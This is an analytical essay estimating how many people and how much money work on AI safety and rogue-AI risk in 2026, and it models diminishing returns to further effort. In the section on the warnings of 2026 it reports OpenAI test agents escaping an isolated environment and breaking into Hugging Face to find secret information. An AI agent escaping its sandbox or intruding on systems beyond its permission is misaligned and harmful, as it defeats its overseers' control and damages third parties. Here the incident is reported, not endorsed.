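The 1,100 figure dates from September 2025. If the field has kept growing by between 21% and 40% a year, it had about 1,400 to 1,700 FTEs by December 2026. Removing the likely overcounts from the 1,100 lowers the bottom of that range to about 1,200. Growth could have been faster, since training programmes expected more than 2,000 graduates in 2026, but most of them won't have found full-time jobs in the field yet.

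A full count of the people who deliberately work on AI safety, including academics and company staff, would come to about 2,000 to 5,500. Conference papers suggest 1,400 to 3,800 technical researchers, and non-technical staff might add 400 to 700. Company employees who appear neither on the list nor in conference papers might add 300, going by Glass.ai, or as many as 1,000 if the companies are right that Glass.ai missed a lot of people.

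An estimated 500 to 3,500 people, roughly, work on rogue AI. The low end includes only dedicated organisations and is based on the assumption that about 40% of their work is on the problem. The high end includes the wider field and is based on the 63% share from the conference papers.

| Who counts | FTEs worldwide, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Staff of organisations known for AI safety | 1,200–1,700 |
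| Everyone who deliberately works on AI safety | 2,000–5,500 |
| Everyone who deliberately works on rogue AI | 500–3,500 |

Todd estimated, from his knowledge of the organisations involved, that thousands of people work on misalignment, which fits only the upper part of the last range. He may be counting people who divide their time, or company staff whom outsiders can't see. 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster but had not published them when he wrote. A middle guess of 1,500 to 2,000 FTEs on rogue AI seems reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

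Counting everyone whose research might help by accident would add tens of thousands of people. The larger total isn't much use, because nobody knows whether 5% of their work is relevant to rogue-AI risk or almost none of it is.

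## How much money and public attention the problem gets

Money for AI safety is growing much faster than the number of people who work on it. Staff numbers have grown by perhaps 21% to 40% a year, while the main philanthropic funders expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The claim that the problem gets little money will therefore go out of date sooner than the claim that few people work on it. Public attention also surged after a series of incidents and warnings in the summer of 2026, so the claim that nobody talks about the problem is already wrong.

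### What philanthropists give

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

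The grantmaking platform Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, covers 13 funders. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Eight others | 67 | 202 |
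| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

80,000 Hours estimated 2020 spending on the problem at about $50 million, so the 2026 total is about 37 times as large. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, a dollar given in 2026 does about a thirty-seventh as much good as a dollar given in 2020.

### How firm the total is

The total includes some money twice because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund. The traceable double counting comes to less than $20 million in 2026, or only about 1% of the total.

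The estimates matter more. Longview's $200 million is a target from a recruitment page that it has since taken down, and it directed only a little over $60 million to AI in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its interests, including animal welfare. Astralis had raised about $60 million by August. Using $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $60 million for Astralis and the 2025 figures for Longview and Macroscopic brings the total down to about $1.5 billion.

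Coefficient Giving's $1 billion figure is also hard to check from outside. When Manifund looked, Coefficient's public database showed about $287 million in relevant grants for 2026. Three large grants missing from the database bring the total to roughly $530 million. The rest may be unpublished or still to come.

Commitments can also cover more than one year. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, is getting more than $70 million over two years. If the typical commitment lasts two years, grantees will spend about half of the 2026 money in the first twelve months.

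Other omissions make the total too low. The table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which listed $7 million in grants for 2025, and Nvidia, which has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund's database lists more than 800 funders, most of them presumably small. Astralis gave out money in 2025 but has no 2025 figure in the table, so the true growth from 2025 to 2026 is probably a little less than the table shows.

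Nobody publishes the share of this money that goes to work on rogue AI. Redwood's work is directly about rogue AI, while the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme also covers biological threats and the safety of young users. If the share is similar to the 40% to 63% assumed for the workforce, philanthropists are committing between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion to work on rogue AI in 2026.

Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison. In 2023 effective altruists debated how much money AI safety would need to stop being neglected. One thought it should be funded like climate change, with governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Another compared it with the most dangerous biological risks, which by one estimate received about $1 billion a year. On the logarithmic model, someone who thinks k is ten times as large for AI safety as for these biological risks would switch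 to them only once AI safety received more than $10 billion a year.

### Governments and AI companies

Governments pay for some AI safety research, often together with private donors. The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that had grown to more than £27 million by February, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That total includes contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropists. In the United States, the research agencies DARPA and NSF run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

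These sums are small next to Coefficient Giving's, though they leave out what governments spend on their own institutes' staff and computers. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that government institutes had found it hard to keep staff.

AI companies may spend more on safety than governments do, but they publish little about this spending. The most useful figure is from Anthropic, which used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Of the part of that computing directed by AI agents, 12% went to safety. Both percentages exclude the large amount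 of computing used to serve customers, so some news reports were wrong to say that safety gets 6% to 12% of all the company's computing.

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development, including salaries and computing, in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. At that rate, if computing made up between half and all of the spending, 6% of computing spending would be about $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year.

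This is a rough estimate based on one week at one company, and it covers misuse as well as rogue AI. It leaves out the salaries of safety researchers, who usually need less computing power than people training large models. But it suggests that Anthropic may spend about as much on safety as all the philanthropists in the table except Coefficient Giving. Anthropic and the philanthropists would together spend roughly $2 billion to $3 billion.

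A donor might reasonably leave company money out of the total, because companies choose projects that suit their own products and don't fund their critics. A student deciding where to work should probably include it, since it pays for many of the jobs they might take and much of the research they might do.

### The money that may follow

Far more money could become available. Berger told Smith that people and foundations enriched by OpenAI and Anthropic might soon give away around $40 billion a year, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces the figure to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for charity. Giving away 10% of that a year would come to $37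 billion.

Both numbers in that calculation are uncertain, because the assets depend on the volatile share prices of two companies and nobody has given away money on this scale before. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* cautions that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single figure of $40 billion suggests.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so part of this wealth now has a market price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes an early estimate of $156 billion for the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and the shares it will add to match them. It assumed a price of about $95 a share. Two trading days later the price had fallen below $88, and the same commitments were worth $144 billion.

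The founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the initial offering price. Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't settled who will get the money or when. They must wait up to a year before selling, though they may be able to sell some shares after about six months. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but don't have to pay anything to a charity for years.

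OpenAI has delayed its listing, but its foundation already has money to give. The foundation has pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience, and planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its programmes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it gave away only about $7.6 million. By the end of September 2026 it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, Manifund notes, so its giving has grown quickly but is still far short of its targets.

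The donors may also prefer other causes. Charities working on extreme poverty and wild animals are preparing for Anthropic money, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would donate to a savings programme for American children. If $40 billion a year arrives and 5% goes to AI safety, that is $2 billion, enough to double the philanthropic total. If only half arrives and 1% goes to AI safety, that is $200 million, an amount Coefficient Giving could commit in a busy month.

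AI safety has lost expected funding before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did the charitable fund its founders had set up, and people had already left their jobs expecting grants. Anthropic is a very different company, but its shares can fall too. The Next Web points out that if they do, there will be less money for checking AI systems, perhaps just when it is most needed. The loss would matter less if the shares fell because AI had stopped improving, since the danger would also be smaller, and much more if a rise in interest rates cut the value of the donations while the models kept getting more capable.

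### Compared with spending on capabilities

AI companies attract far more money than AI safety does. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and received about $11 billion more in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed. These three sums total about $214 billion, or $116 for every dollar that philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

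Money raised isn't the same as money spent on capabilities, because some of it will be spent over several years and some will pay for computers that answer customers' questions. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's research and development spending is closer to what it spends on capabilities, though it includes some safety research. The ratio changes roughly tenfold depending on which figure is used.

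| 2026 figure for AI companies | Amount | Per dollar of AI safety philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D, at its first-half rate | $19.5 billion | $11 |
| Anthropic's computing, at its third-quarter rate | about $40 billion | $22 |
| Money raised by OpenAI and Anthropic | $214 billion | $116 |

The first two rows cover a single company, so they understate the imbalance across the industry. The last row overstates it, since it counts money that won't go to research and leaves out the companies' own safety work. Within Anthropic, safety gets 6% of the computing power for research, or about $1 for every $16 of other work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, calls the companies' investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to the money that makes their systems more powerful. That is an exaggeration for Anthropic, but the imbalance is large on any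 of these measures.

### What the ratio says about the next dollar

How much good the next dollar for safety would do depends partly on whether more capable AI systems need more safety work.

Some of the work needed to manage rogue-AI risk clearly grows with the number of AI agents in use. Anthropic has more than 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The company has to monitor what they do, and if the number of agents doubles, there is twice as much to monitor. If the monitoring budget then stays the same, more agents go unchecked, and extra money would plainly be useful.

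Other work only has to be done once. Suppose that $5 billion of research would produce a reliable way to stop models hiding their goals. At $1 billion a year, researchers would finish in five years whether companies spent $50 billion or $500 billion a year on capabilities, even though the ratio of safety to capabilities spending would be ten times lower in the second case.

Capabilities spending can still bring the deadline forward. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If dangerous systems were six years away at the old pace, the five-year research programme would have finished in time. At twice the pace, they would be three years away and the programme would be $2 billion short. A donor would then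 have good reason to give more now because little time is left, not because of the ratio.

Even if the need for safety work does grow with capabilities, the ratio may not reveal what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose that safety depends on the ratio of safety spending S to capabilities spending C, with logarithmic returns:

k ln(S/C) = k ln S − k ln C.

The value of the next safety dollar is the derivative with respect to S, which is k/S and doesn't depend on C. If companies double their spending on capabilities, everyone is less safe, but an extra safety dollar does as much good as before unless k has risen too. With a different curve, the ratio could matter a great deal. In the monitoring example, each dollar might check the same number of agents until all are covered, after which the next dollar would be worthless.

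In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service the customers lose. In the model, the benefit of moving computing power from customers to safety early on depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 75%, the policy reduces it to 51%, a drop of 24 percentage points. If it is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%, a drop of 11 points.

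Taking the computing power from capabilities research instead also gives safety researchers more time to prepare, because each new capability arrives later. But customers wait longer for better services. In Gan's main case, the best policy that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better than taking computing power from customers alone. These results come from assumed numbers, so they don't show what a real company would achieve, but they do show that two ways of improving the ratio can have different benefits and drawbacks.

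The ratio matters more to governments and company boards, which can change both sides of it, than to a student deciding where to work.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a swarm of AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents exploited a flaw in another company's software to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for secret information they could use in the test. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that Anthropic and Meta then reviewed their own testing and found breaches they hadn't known about.

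Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 170 million views within a week. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay calling for companies to pace their work so that safety could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said much the same.

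Politicians responded quickly. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety limits, and to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Developers who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Common Dreams reported that Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill in the British Parliament to ban systems that could disempower the state.

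The American public is worried too. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These answers suggest that the public has heard of the problem, but they don't show that people think about it often or would vote on it, because it is easy to tell a pollster that you are concerned.

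### Whether attention turns into work

Public attention doesn't crowd a field the way workers and money do. Someone who reads Coxon's post hasn't done any of the research that a student might otherwise do. But attention can bring in workers and money later, so it matters to students whether it does.

In 2023, when the success of ChatGPT had put AI risk in the headlines, Carl Shulman, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, suggested watching whether media attention would lead more than a few hundred people to work on the problem itself without getting distracted, and whether governments would give it priority when it conflicted with their other goals, such as winning a race to build AI. After Covid-19, he had seen attention fail to make governments take the worst pandemics seriously. Congress rejected a pandemic prevention plan that he thought was pretty good, and engineered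 pandemics stayed off the political agenda.

The field has probably passed the first part of the test. A middle guess is that the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,000 people work full-time on rogue AI, well above a few hundred. But the estimates for late 2026 extend growth rates from a count made in September 2025, so we can't tell from them whether anyone joined because of Hugging Face or Coxon. Much of the earlier growth may have come from the attention in 2023, or from funders who had worried about AI for years.

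Funding rose faster, and Coefficient Giving had a record August straight after the Hugging Face hack. It gives reasons other than the hack, including rapid progress in AI and its own shorter forecasts for when AI will transform the world. It also wants organisations to be ready for the new donors, because hiring and planning take time. It had already more than doubled its commitments in 2025, before the hack.

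Attention did produce some work directly. After the hack, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate, and three of their researchers each spent six days at its offices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, much deeper access to its models and training. The company linked this partly to promises it had made under an agreement with the White House. These evaluators are working on the problem that caused the alarm, so this looks like the conversion of attention into work that Shulman had in mind, though on a small scale.

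Governments have done less well on the second part. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, rejected new rules and said that only China was happy about the worry. The race was the sort of competing goal that Shulman meant, and here it took priority over safety. The congressional bills would put safety first, but Congress has not passed the ban. California has gone further. Its governor ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations, and its attorney general sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

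Attention has also faded before. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, but companies carried on. In September 2026 Common Dreams wrote that there was little sign of governments preparing to restrain the industry together. So rogue AI is no longer neglected in public discussion, but that discussion has so far changed the actions of funders and companies more than those of national governments.

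### Whether it already gets too much attention

Some critics think this attention is itself a problem. Linnea Laestadius, who studies AI and public health at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, wasn't surprised by the September warnings, because AI developers have talked about catastrophe for a long time. She told Kokal, in *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight*, that it was important to focus on more immediate risks, such as surveillance, damage to the environment and education, and the exploitation of workers in poorer countries who help to train models. She suggested that companies may prefer to talk about catastrophe instead. Other critics have dismissed the warnings as marketing, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful.

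This is a reasonable suspicion about chief executives, who choose what to publicise and might welcome rules that suit their own companies. It fits the staff less well, because Coxon gave up his job to make his accusation and the employees who signed the petition were asking for their employers to slow down.

The claim that worry about extinction pushes out other worries is harder to judge. Newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time, so attention to rogue AI can leave less for issues such as facial recognition. But concern about one danger can also make people more willing to regulate the whole industry. In the same week as Coxon's resignation, campaigners in Warsaw had about 30 robots chant for stronger AI rules outside Poland's digital ministry, and one slogan was about protecting jobs. One protest isn't enough evidence to tell which effect is larger. To find out, someone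 would have to track whether coverage of present harms falls when coverage of extinction rises.

The critics could be right about attention but wrong about money or staff. Even if newspapers write far too much about extinction, 2,000 people could still be too few to prevent it. Companies and foundations also pay for work on present harms. Anthropic, for example, has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, which is more than Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

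## Do returns fall as more people join?

Philanthropists expect to give AI safety about 3.3 times as much in 2026 as they gave in 2025. If returns diminish quickly, the next dollar will then do much less good, but counting dollars or researchers can't show how quickly they diminish. AI safety is too young to have a long record, so most of the evidence comes from older fields such as computer chips and medicine.

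### Four rates of decline

Suppose that the next unit of resources does an amount of good equal to

k / R^η,

where R is the amount already at work, k is a constant, and η (the Greek letter eta) sets how quickly returns diminish. If a field grows by a factor of g, the good done by the next unit falls by a factor of g^η. The table works this out for the 3.3-fold rise in philanthropic funding since 2025 and for the rise since 2020, which is about 37-fold.

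| η | How the total good grows | Fall after a 3.3-fold rise | Fall after a 37-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In proportion to resources | 1 (no fall) | 1 (no fall) |
| 0.5 | With the square root of resources | 1.8 | 6 |
| 1 | By the same amount with each doubling | 3.3 | 37 |
| 2 | Towards a ceiling | 11 | 1,370 |

When η is 0, returns are constant. If people are clearing rubbish from a yard, the fifth person carries away about as much as the first, until the rubbish is gone. When η is 0.5, a field needs four times the resources to achieve twice as much. When η is 1, returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours usually assumes. When η is 2, there is a limit to what the field can achieve, and each doubling of resources halves the distance to it.

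A donor might have thought in 2020 that a dollar for AI safety did 100 times as much good as a dollar for malaria nets. If nothing has changed since then except the 37-fold rise in AI safety funding, a dollar for AI safety still does 100 times as much good if η is 0, about 16 times as much if η is 0.5, and 2.7 times as much if η is 1 (logarithmic returns). If η is 2, it now does less than a tenth as much good as a dollar for nets, and the donor should have switched to nets once AI safety funding had risen tenfold. Donors who agree on every funding figure and on how dangerous AI is could therefore still reach very different conclusions about where to give, because they assume different values of η.

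They can't use the 80,000 Hours formula to settle who is right, because tractability changes as the field grows unless η is 1. If η is 0.5 and a field quadruples, for example, neglectedness falls by a factor of four but tractability doubles. Someone who updates the neglectedness score each year but not the tractability score is assuming that η is 1, perhaps without realising it.

### Easy problems first

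The usual reason to expect diminishing returns is that people do the easiest work first. Cotton-Barratt explains why this should often produce logarithmic returns. For example, if a field has ten problems that take a day each, ten that take ten days each and ten that take a hundred days each, researchers who start with the easiest will spend 10 days on the first batch, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third. Solving each batch does about as much good as solving the one before but takes ten times as much work.

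This assumes that hard problems are, on average, no more valuable to solve than easy ones, which may not be true of AI safety. Keeping control of a system much cleverer than its overseers is probably harder than stopping a chatbot from flattering its users, and doing so is surely more valuable. If problems that take ten times as much work are also ten times as valuable, returns are constant.

Researchers also can't always tell which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt used a spreadsheet to model the opposite extreme, in which they know nothing about difficulty and divide their time equally among all the unsolved problems. The model had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. As total work rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of about 4, compared with 5 under logarithmic returns. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only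 about 1.4, compared with 2, because few problems remained and each got a larger share of the effort. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9 over the same range. So even complete ignorance about which problems are easy may not change the pattern much. Cotton-Barratt also doubts that most fields run out of problems this way, since more work on a subject usually raises more questions.

A field could depart further from the pattern of falling returns if people choose their work badly. One critic of 80,000 Hours' framework looked through a list of 76 British animal charities and counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider by far the largest problem in that area. A newcomer to such a crowded field might still find excellent work that nobody has done. New tools can also make more good work possible. Cheap satellites, for instance, now let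 campaigners respond quickly to deforestation that earlier campaigners could not have seen.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, in which partial progress is worthless, also gives a figure for what the next person adds. Suppose that finding a reliable way to stop AI models hiding their goals would take between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, and that every doubling within that range is equally likely to bring the solution. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time researchers have done z units of work is

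ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then adds ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10 percentage points, to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds the same 10 points for ten times as much work. The chance that the next unit of work solves the problem is the slope of the curve, 1/(z ln(y/x)), which is inversely proportional to z.

That is how things look before anyone starts. If researchers have already done z units of work and failed, they can rule out every difficulty below z, and the chance for the next unit becomes

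1 / (z ln(y/z)).

After 100 fruitless researcher-years, the next researcher-year has a 1 in 460 chance of solving the problem. After 1,000, it has a 1 in 2,300 chance. Ten times as much work therefore makes the next year a fifth as valuable, rather than a tenth. This is mildly good news for people who join a field late, but it assumes that 10,000 researcher-years would definitely be enough. If the problem might be impossible, each failure is also evidence that it is impossible.

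Logarithmic returns also limit how much problems can differ in tractability. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. For a problem ten times as tractable, the next doubling would almost certainly solve it, and important problems that easy usually get solved quickly. A problem a tenth as tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. With that much, people could probably do most things that are possible. One effective altruist concluded that most problems worth considering fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

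Problems vary much more in importance and crowdedness than in tractability. 80,000 Hours' scores for scale cover eight powers of ten, and those for neglectedness cover six. If tractability really varies only a hundredfold, guessing at it will usually lead to a smaller mistake than misjudging the size of the problem. The exceptions are problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. Some people would put the control of superintelligent AI in that group, and if they are right, the hundredfold range does not apply to it.

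### What happened in older fields

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that returns to science are logarithmic. He observed that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources they used grew exponentially. For example, if resources double every fifteen years and major discoveries come at a constant rate, each doubling yields the same number of discoveries. Cotton-Barratt, who developed his own theory before he came across Rescher's, notes a similar pattern in American medicine. Regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while drug companies' research spending has grown exponentially, though a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason.

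He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. The first number grew with the logarithm of the second in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones, which corresponds to an η of 0.5. AI safety is a new field, so its returns may be diminishing more slowly than 80,000 Hours assumes. But the number of first-rate contributors is a rough measure of progress, since a field can have many of them and still make little headway.

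The best-known evidence comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of people researching it. Chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for nearly half a century, or roughly 35% growth a year. By the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor. For crops such as corn and wheat, it fell by about 5% a year. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

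These figures measure percentage growth, which can hide large differences in absolute growth. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 and going from a billion to two billion are both doublings, but the second adds a million times as many transistors. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that chipmakers were adding transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. Dividing by the 18-fold rise in researchers gives a 64,000-fold increase in productivity. Bloom and colleagues admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also asks, in a short comment, why their measure should be the benchmark for "harder".

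Altruists usually care about absolute amounts, because saving 1,000 lives is just as good in a country of 50 million people as in one of 5 million. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues used an absolute measure, the years of life that research saved, and productivity still fell by factors of 1.2 to 25 for heart disease and various cancers. Guzey and colleagues object to using different measures for different industries. They think it makes more sense to give researchers extra credit for later gains in life expectancy, which are harder to achieve, and on that basis they find that medical researchers became 1.2 times as productive. That may be a fairer way to count ideas, but an extra year of life benefits a patient just as much however hard it was to achieve. Bloom and colleagues' medical figures are therefore the most relevant for someone deciding where to do good, and they show diminishing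 returns.

AI safety is probably more like medicine than chipmaking, because there is a limit to how much risk anyone can remove. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and three breakthroughs each halve it. The first removes 10 percentage points, the second 5 and the third 2.5. Researchers could keep halving the risk at a steady rate and still do less good each time.

None of this gives a value for η a student could put into the formula. Research productivity is an average over everyone in a field, while a student needs to know what one more person would add. The comparisons also span decades, so they mix two effects. Earlier researchers may have used up the easy ideas, and more people working at the same time may be duplicating one another's work. A newcomer can reduce duplication by picking an unusual project, but can't make a discovery that has already been made.

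### When the first workers achieve nothing

The discussion so far has assumed that even a small effort achieves something. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer with a lump of hardened magma in her field. She can't lift it alone, but she and her wife can lift it together. The first worker achieves nothing alone, but adding a second, equally strong worker gets the lump lifted. If the farmer judged what more workers could do by what the first one achieved, she would never hire anyone.

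Plenty of projects have fixed costs like this. A water treatment plant cleans no water until it has been built, and after that each day of operation cleans about as much as the day before. Social customs can also have tipping points. Footbinding lasted for a thousand years in China, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. An evaluator who judged the campaign against it only by its results a few years before the tipping point would have advised donors not to fund it.

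Many political efforts achieve little until support reaches a threshold. In a parliament of 101 members, a bill needs 51 votes to pass, so the first 50 achieve nothing without one more. A treaty to stop companies training dangerous AI systems might do very little if the United States signed and China didn't, but a great deal if both signed.

Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, thinks effective altruists could miss projects whose returns rise as more people join, because they assume that returns diminish. In his example, two people each choose between a quick project and an ambitious one that needs them both. If both choose the quick project, they do 1 unit of good between them. If they split up, they do 0.6, because the one on the ambitious project achieves nothing. If both choose the ambitious project, they do 2 units. Once both have started on the quick project, each stays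 because switching alone would make things worse, even though switching together would double their impact. Broi leaves open whether effective altruists have missed any such project, but he worries that their usual methods wouldn't find one.

Some solutions are worth nothing until they are complete. A fusion reactor that is 95% finished generates no electricity. If a reactor needs exactly 1,000 researcher-years and gets only that many, the last year matters as much as the first, because the project would fail without either. The critic who counted the animal charities suggests that making advanced AI safe may be like this, if any small error in a system's goals is enough to cause a catastrophe.

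We also have less reason to expect diminishing returns among charities than among firms. A bakery whose cost per loaf falls as it grows will undercut its rivals, take their customers and keep expanding until growth no longer lowers that cost. The firms that survive in a competitive market therefore usually face constant or diminishing returns. A campaign that would work much better with ten times the staff can't easily borrow the money to prove it, and many donors wouldn't notice if it did, so it may stay too small for years. Only a few charities have donors who follow the evidence closely enough to reward such an improvement.

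### A crowded cause that beats an empty one

Suppose that campaigners in each of two countries want a law that would save 10,000 lives. Politicians ignore a small campaign. A medium-sized one gains allies quickly, and a very large one has already persuaded nearly everyone who is open to persuasion. An S-shaped curve fits this description. One such curve is

expected lives saved = 10,000 × R² / (R² + 300²),

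where R is the number of campaigners. With 300 campaigners, the law has an even chance of passing. The slope of the curve gives the value of one more campaigner:

10,000 × 2R × 300² / (R² + 300²)².

| Campaigners already at work | Chance that the law passes | Expected lives saved by one more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3% | 10.5 |
| 200 | 31% | 21.3 |
| 600 | 80% | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 1.5 |

If one country has 50 campaigners and the other has 200, a newcomer does twice as much good by joining the larger campaign. Under the logarithmic model, the newcomer would instead do four times as much good in the smaller one.

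If the larger campaign has 600 people, though, the smaller one is the better choice. Increasing returns don't last, and on this curve they stop at about 170 campaigners. A student who thinks a cause has an S-shaped curve still has to work out where on it the cause is, which is much harder than counting the people.

### Thresholds that nobody can see

People who campaign for a law seldom know how many campaigners it will take to pass it, and Broi accepts that this uncertainty may bring back diminishing returns. If the law might need ten campaigners or ten thousand, each newcomer has some chance of being the one who gets it passed, and that chance shrinks as the campaign grows. The same arithmetic applies to a research problem of unknown difficulty. The law still either passes or fails, but the expected result rises smoothly as people join, and a student can only act on the expected result.

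This reply holds when the uncertainty is very wide, but it fails when people know roughly how much a job will require. When Covid-19 appeared, hardly anyone had worked on a vaccine for it, so the problem was almost completely neglected. But clearly nobody could vaccinate billions of people for $2 million. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have added almost nothing to the chance of success, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have added a lot. Cotton-Barratt makes the same exception for any task that includes a large, predictable amount of work. If part of the job is certain to take 1,000 units of work, the first few hundred units can't finish it, however uncertain the rest is.

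Narrower uncertainty can even produce increasing returns. Suppose a bill needs between 900 and 1,100 campaigners, with every number equally likely, and 1,000 have tried without success. The next campaigner has a 1 in 100 chance of being decisive, and if the bill still fails, the one after has a slightly better chance. In the earlier research example, where the difficulty could be anything from 10 to 10,000, the next unit of work after 1,000 failures had only a 1 in 2,300 chance. So wide uncertainty smooths the returns curve but makes any one person less likely to be decisive. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that people who treat a problem's difficulty as known can badly overrate the value of working on it, and mentions open questions in AI alignment as a possible case.

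Côté and Steuwer draw a different lesson from not knowing where the threshold is. A method that can only detect steady benefits will give a low score to every campaign that hasn't yet reached its tipping point, including those about to succeed, so a low score is poor evidence that a campaign is worse than handing out bednets. That seems right, but a low score is equally poor evidence that the campaign is better. Many movements use a lot of people's time and never reach a tipping point, and Côté and Steuwer themselves mention Occupy as one that did very little good.

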